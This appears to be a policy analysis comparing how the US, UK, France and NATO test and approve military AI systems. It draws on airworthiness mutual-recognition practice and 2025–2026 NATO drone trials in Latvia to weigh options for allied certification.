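If a British unit in Estonia wants to borrow the US Army's target-recognition drone, JSP 936 requires the responsible British officer to be satisfied that the foreign AI meets British policy. The unit also needs a statement of ethical assurance. American approval does not remove the officer's duty. The officer needs much the same evidence package that the Marine Corps would need, but the US Army has more reasons to withhold it from a foreign military.

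The rule is weaker when Britain lends its own drone to Estonia. The British officer only "should" check, as far as possible, that Estonia will use it in line with British policy. That is probably realistic, since Britain can't supervise Estonian operators.

France divides the work differently from both countries. Its central armaments agency, the DGA, buys major equipment for all the services and runs its own test centers. The DGA checks whether a system meets its technical specification, and then the service that will use the system tries it with troops.

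| | United States | United Kingdom | France |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | A test manual for AI-enabled and autonomous systems; a separate review of some autonomous weapons | Nearly all defense projects that use AI | General rules for military equipment; no public AI directive as detailed as Britain's is apparent |
| Who approves | Usually a service official; senior Pentagon officials for some autonomous weapons | The organization itself, a defense-wide body, a senior civil servant or a minister, depending on the risk | The DGA on technical compliance; the service on military use |
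| Main evidence | Data and model cards, withheld test data, operational tests, monitoring | Separate verification, tests at and beyond the edge of operating conditions, retests, annual statements | The DGA's technical trials, then the service's trials with troops |

Better evidence would not resolve every difference between these countries. In 2021 the French defense ministry's ethics committee advised France to renounce fully autonomous lethal weapons but accept partly autonomous ones under conditions. American policy allows approval of both. A French commander could accept every American test result for a fully autonomous weapon and still be unable to use it. A commentator on The Cove, an Australian Army site, lists three formulas that Australia's partners use for human control: "appropriate levels of human judgment" in the United States, "appropriate human oversight" in Britain, and "appropriate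 levels of judgment and care" in NATO.

### How nations accept each other's airworthiness approvals

Military aviation shows how one nation can rely on another's approval without handing over its own authority. Many countries have a military airworthiness authority that certifies aircraft designs and oversees the organizations that maintain them. When one recognizes another, it concludes that the other's work is good enough to use in its own decisions. European authorities and several of their partners base this on a shared questionnaire, the Military Authorities Recognition Question Set. The process usually goes like this:

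1. The two authorities agree on the scope. Norway might want to use Italy's certification of designs but not its supervision of maintenance.
2. Italy answers the questions, which deal with its legal powers, independence, staff, rules and methods of oversight.
3. Norway checks the answers against documents and may visit to see how the Italians work.
4. Norway records what it recognizes, with any conditions or exceptions.
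5. When Norway buys an aircraft that Italy has certified, it uses the Italian evidence and examines only what differs, such as new equipment or flights in severe icing. It reviews the recognition itself from time to time.

Norway still decides whether its own aircraft may fly, but it saves effort because it has assessed the Italian authority once and can then use that authority's work on many aircraft.

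Because each American service has its own airworthiness authority, an ally that wants to rely on American approvals has to assess each authority separately.

Recognition also fails if the certification evidence is missing. In 2013 Germany canceled the Euro Hawk, a surveillance drone from the same family as NATO's RQ-4D, after concluding that certification for European airspace could cost several hundred million euros more. Italy's later approval of the RQ-4D suggests that the basic design was not the obstacle. A buyer has to secure the evidence in the contract, before paying for the aircraft.

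The method would need changes for AI, because a detector's accuracy depends on local conditions far more than a wing's strength does. Norway could recognize that Italian testers keep their data separate, count errors correctly and report failures, but it would still have to test the detector in snow.

The question about independence could also be awkward for the United States, whose portfolio manager for unmanned systems both buys the systems and oversees their tests. An ally that recognized the American process would want to know about every test requirement that the Barrier Removal Board waives.

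### Purchases, ranges and trials in 2025 and 2026

NATO bought its version of Maven in about six months, which is very fast for the alliance. It does not appear to have published test results or a self-assessment for the software. Maven merges data from many sources, so its reliability depends partly on sensors whose accuracy only their owners know.

NATO has broader plans for testing AI than for approving it. In its revised AI strategy of July 2024, NATO called for an alliance-wide "landscape" for testing AI that would draw on the test centers of DIANA, its accelerator for defense start-ups. DIANA has 182 test centers in 28 countries. NATO also promised a "baseline recommendation" on good practice in testing and certification, which nations could presumably decline to follow. In June 2025, six members (Estonia, Finland, Italy, Latvia, the Netherlands and Sweden) signed a letter of intent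 to create a network of Innovation Ranges. The Latvian range, for uncrewed systems, began its first formal test campaign in March 2026.

Allied leaders endorsed a plan in 2025 to bring new technology into their forces within 24 months. The plan includes "NATO standards of approval that build trust." In July 2026 they announced a counter-drone program worth more than $40 billion over five years, with a marketplace where systems will be "NATO-tested" and "NATO-compatible." NATO's public description does not define either term. If "NATO-tested" means only that a company flew its interceptor at a NATO range, a small country with few testers could easily mistake the label for an approval.

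*At a NATO range in Latvia, hits and misses* (Ruitenberg, 2026) is an eyewitness report of demonstrations held on May 26. Nordic Air Defence's interceptor hit its target, missed and then hit again. Another company, Eraser, failed on its first attempt and succeeded later. Origin Robotics' interceptor destroyed its target. It found and followed the target by itself, but an operator decided whether to set off the warhead.

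Two hits in three attempts are consistent with a true success rate of about 9 to 99 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Latvian Major Modris Kairišs pointed out that the defender has to succeed every time. If each interceptor works 90 percent of the time and ten drones attack, the chance that at least one gets through is 65 percent (1 − 0.9<sup>10</sup>). A 90 percent chance of stopping all ten would require each interceptor to work about 99 percent of the time, and testers would need roughly 300 trials without a failure to show that at 95 percent confidence. The companies flew demonstrations for an audience, in light rain over a cleared square two kilometers wide, and nobody presented them as a full test.

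In October NATO combined three series of experiments in Latvia, on networks, targeting and counter-drone defense. The Latvian Ministry of Defence called the combined series the most ambitious NATO technology experiment yet at the two bases involved. Cazalet, who wrote *Destroying 9 million drones a year* (2026), attended the closing days. Lieutenant General Marcus Annibale, a senior officer at the NATO command that ran the experiments, described them as one chain from sensing to action. That makes them more relevant to the dangers of combining systems than separate demonstrations would be. NATO also used AI in the experiments to help different nations' command systems work together.

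One of Cazalet's photographs shows a target built to resemble a Shahed attack drone, still gliding after an interceptor had struck it. A nation that counts contact as a success would record a hit, while one that judges success by whether the drone could still reach a fuel depot might record a failure.

Other trials have taken place at sea and on land. *NATO trials naval drones in Baltic Sea demo* (Gosselin-Malo, 2025) describes vessels meant to monitor ships near undersea cables. Shephard's *Uncrewed ground vehicles put to the test as NATO eyes autonomous shift* reports that NATO researchers who want common standards for ground robots have influenced the European Land Robot Trials. Public accounts of allied trials tend to describe what took part and give few error rates, so they are better evidence of cooperation than of reliability.

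### A NATO certificate, recognition or separate decisions

Suppose eight nations each bring three AI systems to an operation. If every nation reviews all the others' systems, the coalition needs 168 reviews (8 × 21). If the eight test authorities first assess one another, they need 56 assessments (8 × 7), however many systems arrive later. A single NATO certifier would need 24 reviews, one for each system.

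A common certificate looks like the most efficient option, and small countries would gain the most from it. Latvia, for example, cannot maintain specialists in every kind of learned model. The certificate would also expose mismatches such as the one over gliding targets, because the certifier would have to choose a definition. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026), which deals with civilian AI, argues that joint certification turns standards into practice that people can trust across borders. It proposes one certificate for how an organization manages AI and another for the product. NATO's planned process standard would supply something like the first, but telling the Dutch and Spanish drones apart would require a product certificate.

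NATO has no inspectorate for AI and no product standard for an inspectorate to apply. Creating them would require the consent of governments that have not yet produced even a public process standard. Nations could attach reservations to a certification agreement, as they do to other agreements. They would also have to let a NATO official's decisions bind the national officials who answer to parliaments when a weapon kills the wrong people. A government might accept that for a shared surveillance aircraft but is much less likely to accept it for an armed drone.

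Case-by-case acceptance requires the least from governments and lets each nation consider how it will use a system. It is sensible for a few dangerous weapons, but becomes unworkable when the 24 systems change every month, because each round of updates could require another 168 reviews. Tired officials would probably approve most updates without reading much, so the coalition would get little benefit from independent review despite the paperwork.

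Mutual recognition handles updates better because it covers the testers' methods as well as a particular version of a system. Its main danger is that a country may end up relying on testers it has never examined. For example, if Norway recognizes Italy's testing and Italy recognizes a third country's, Norway may use evidence from that third country. Recognition can also continue after the conditions that justified it have changed, for instance after an ally cuts its test staff. Each agreement should therefore name the tests it covers, exclude approvals that the ally accepted from other countries, and lapse after a major change in the ally's rules or staff.

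The case for a binding certificate is strongest for systems that NATO itself owns, since the alliance already controls their requirements and contracts. For nations' own systems, the most practical first step seems to be for allies to recognize each other's test evidence, with each nation still approving its own use. The Latvian range could try this with a single interceptor. Several nations would agree beforehand on what counts as a hit, watch the same 60 flights and receive the same raw data, including the failures. If they then reached different decisions, they would know whether they disagreed about the interceptor or about how much risk to accept. The trial would also have to include friendly aircraft whose transponders are not transmitting, because an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado in 2003.
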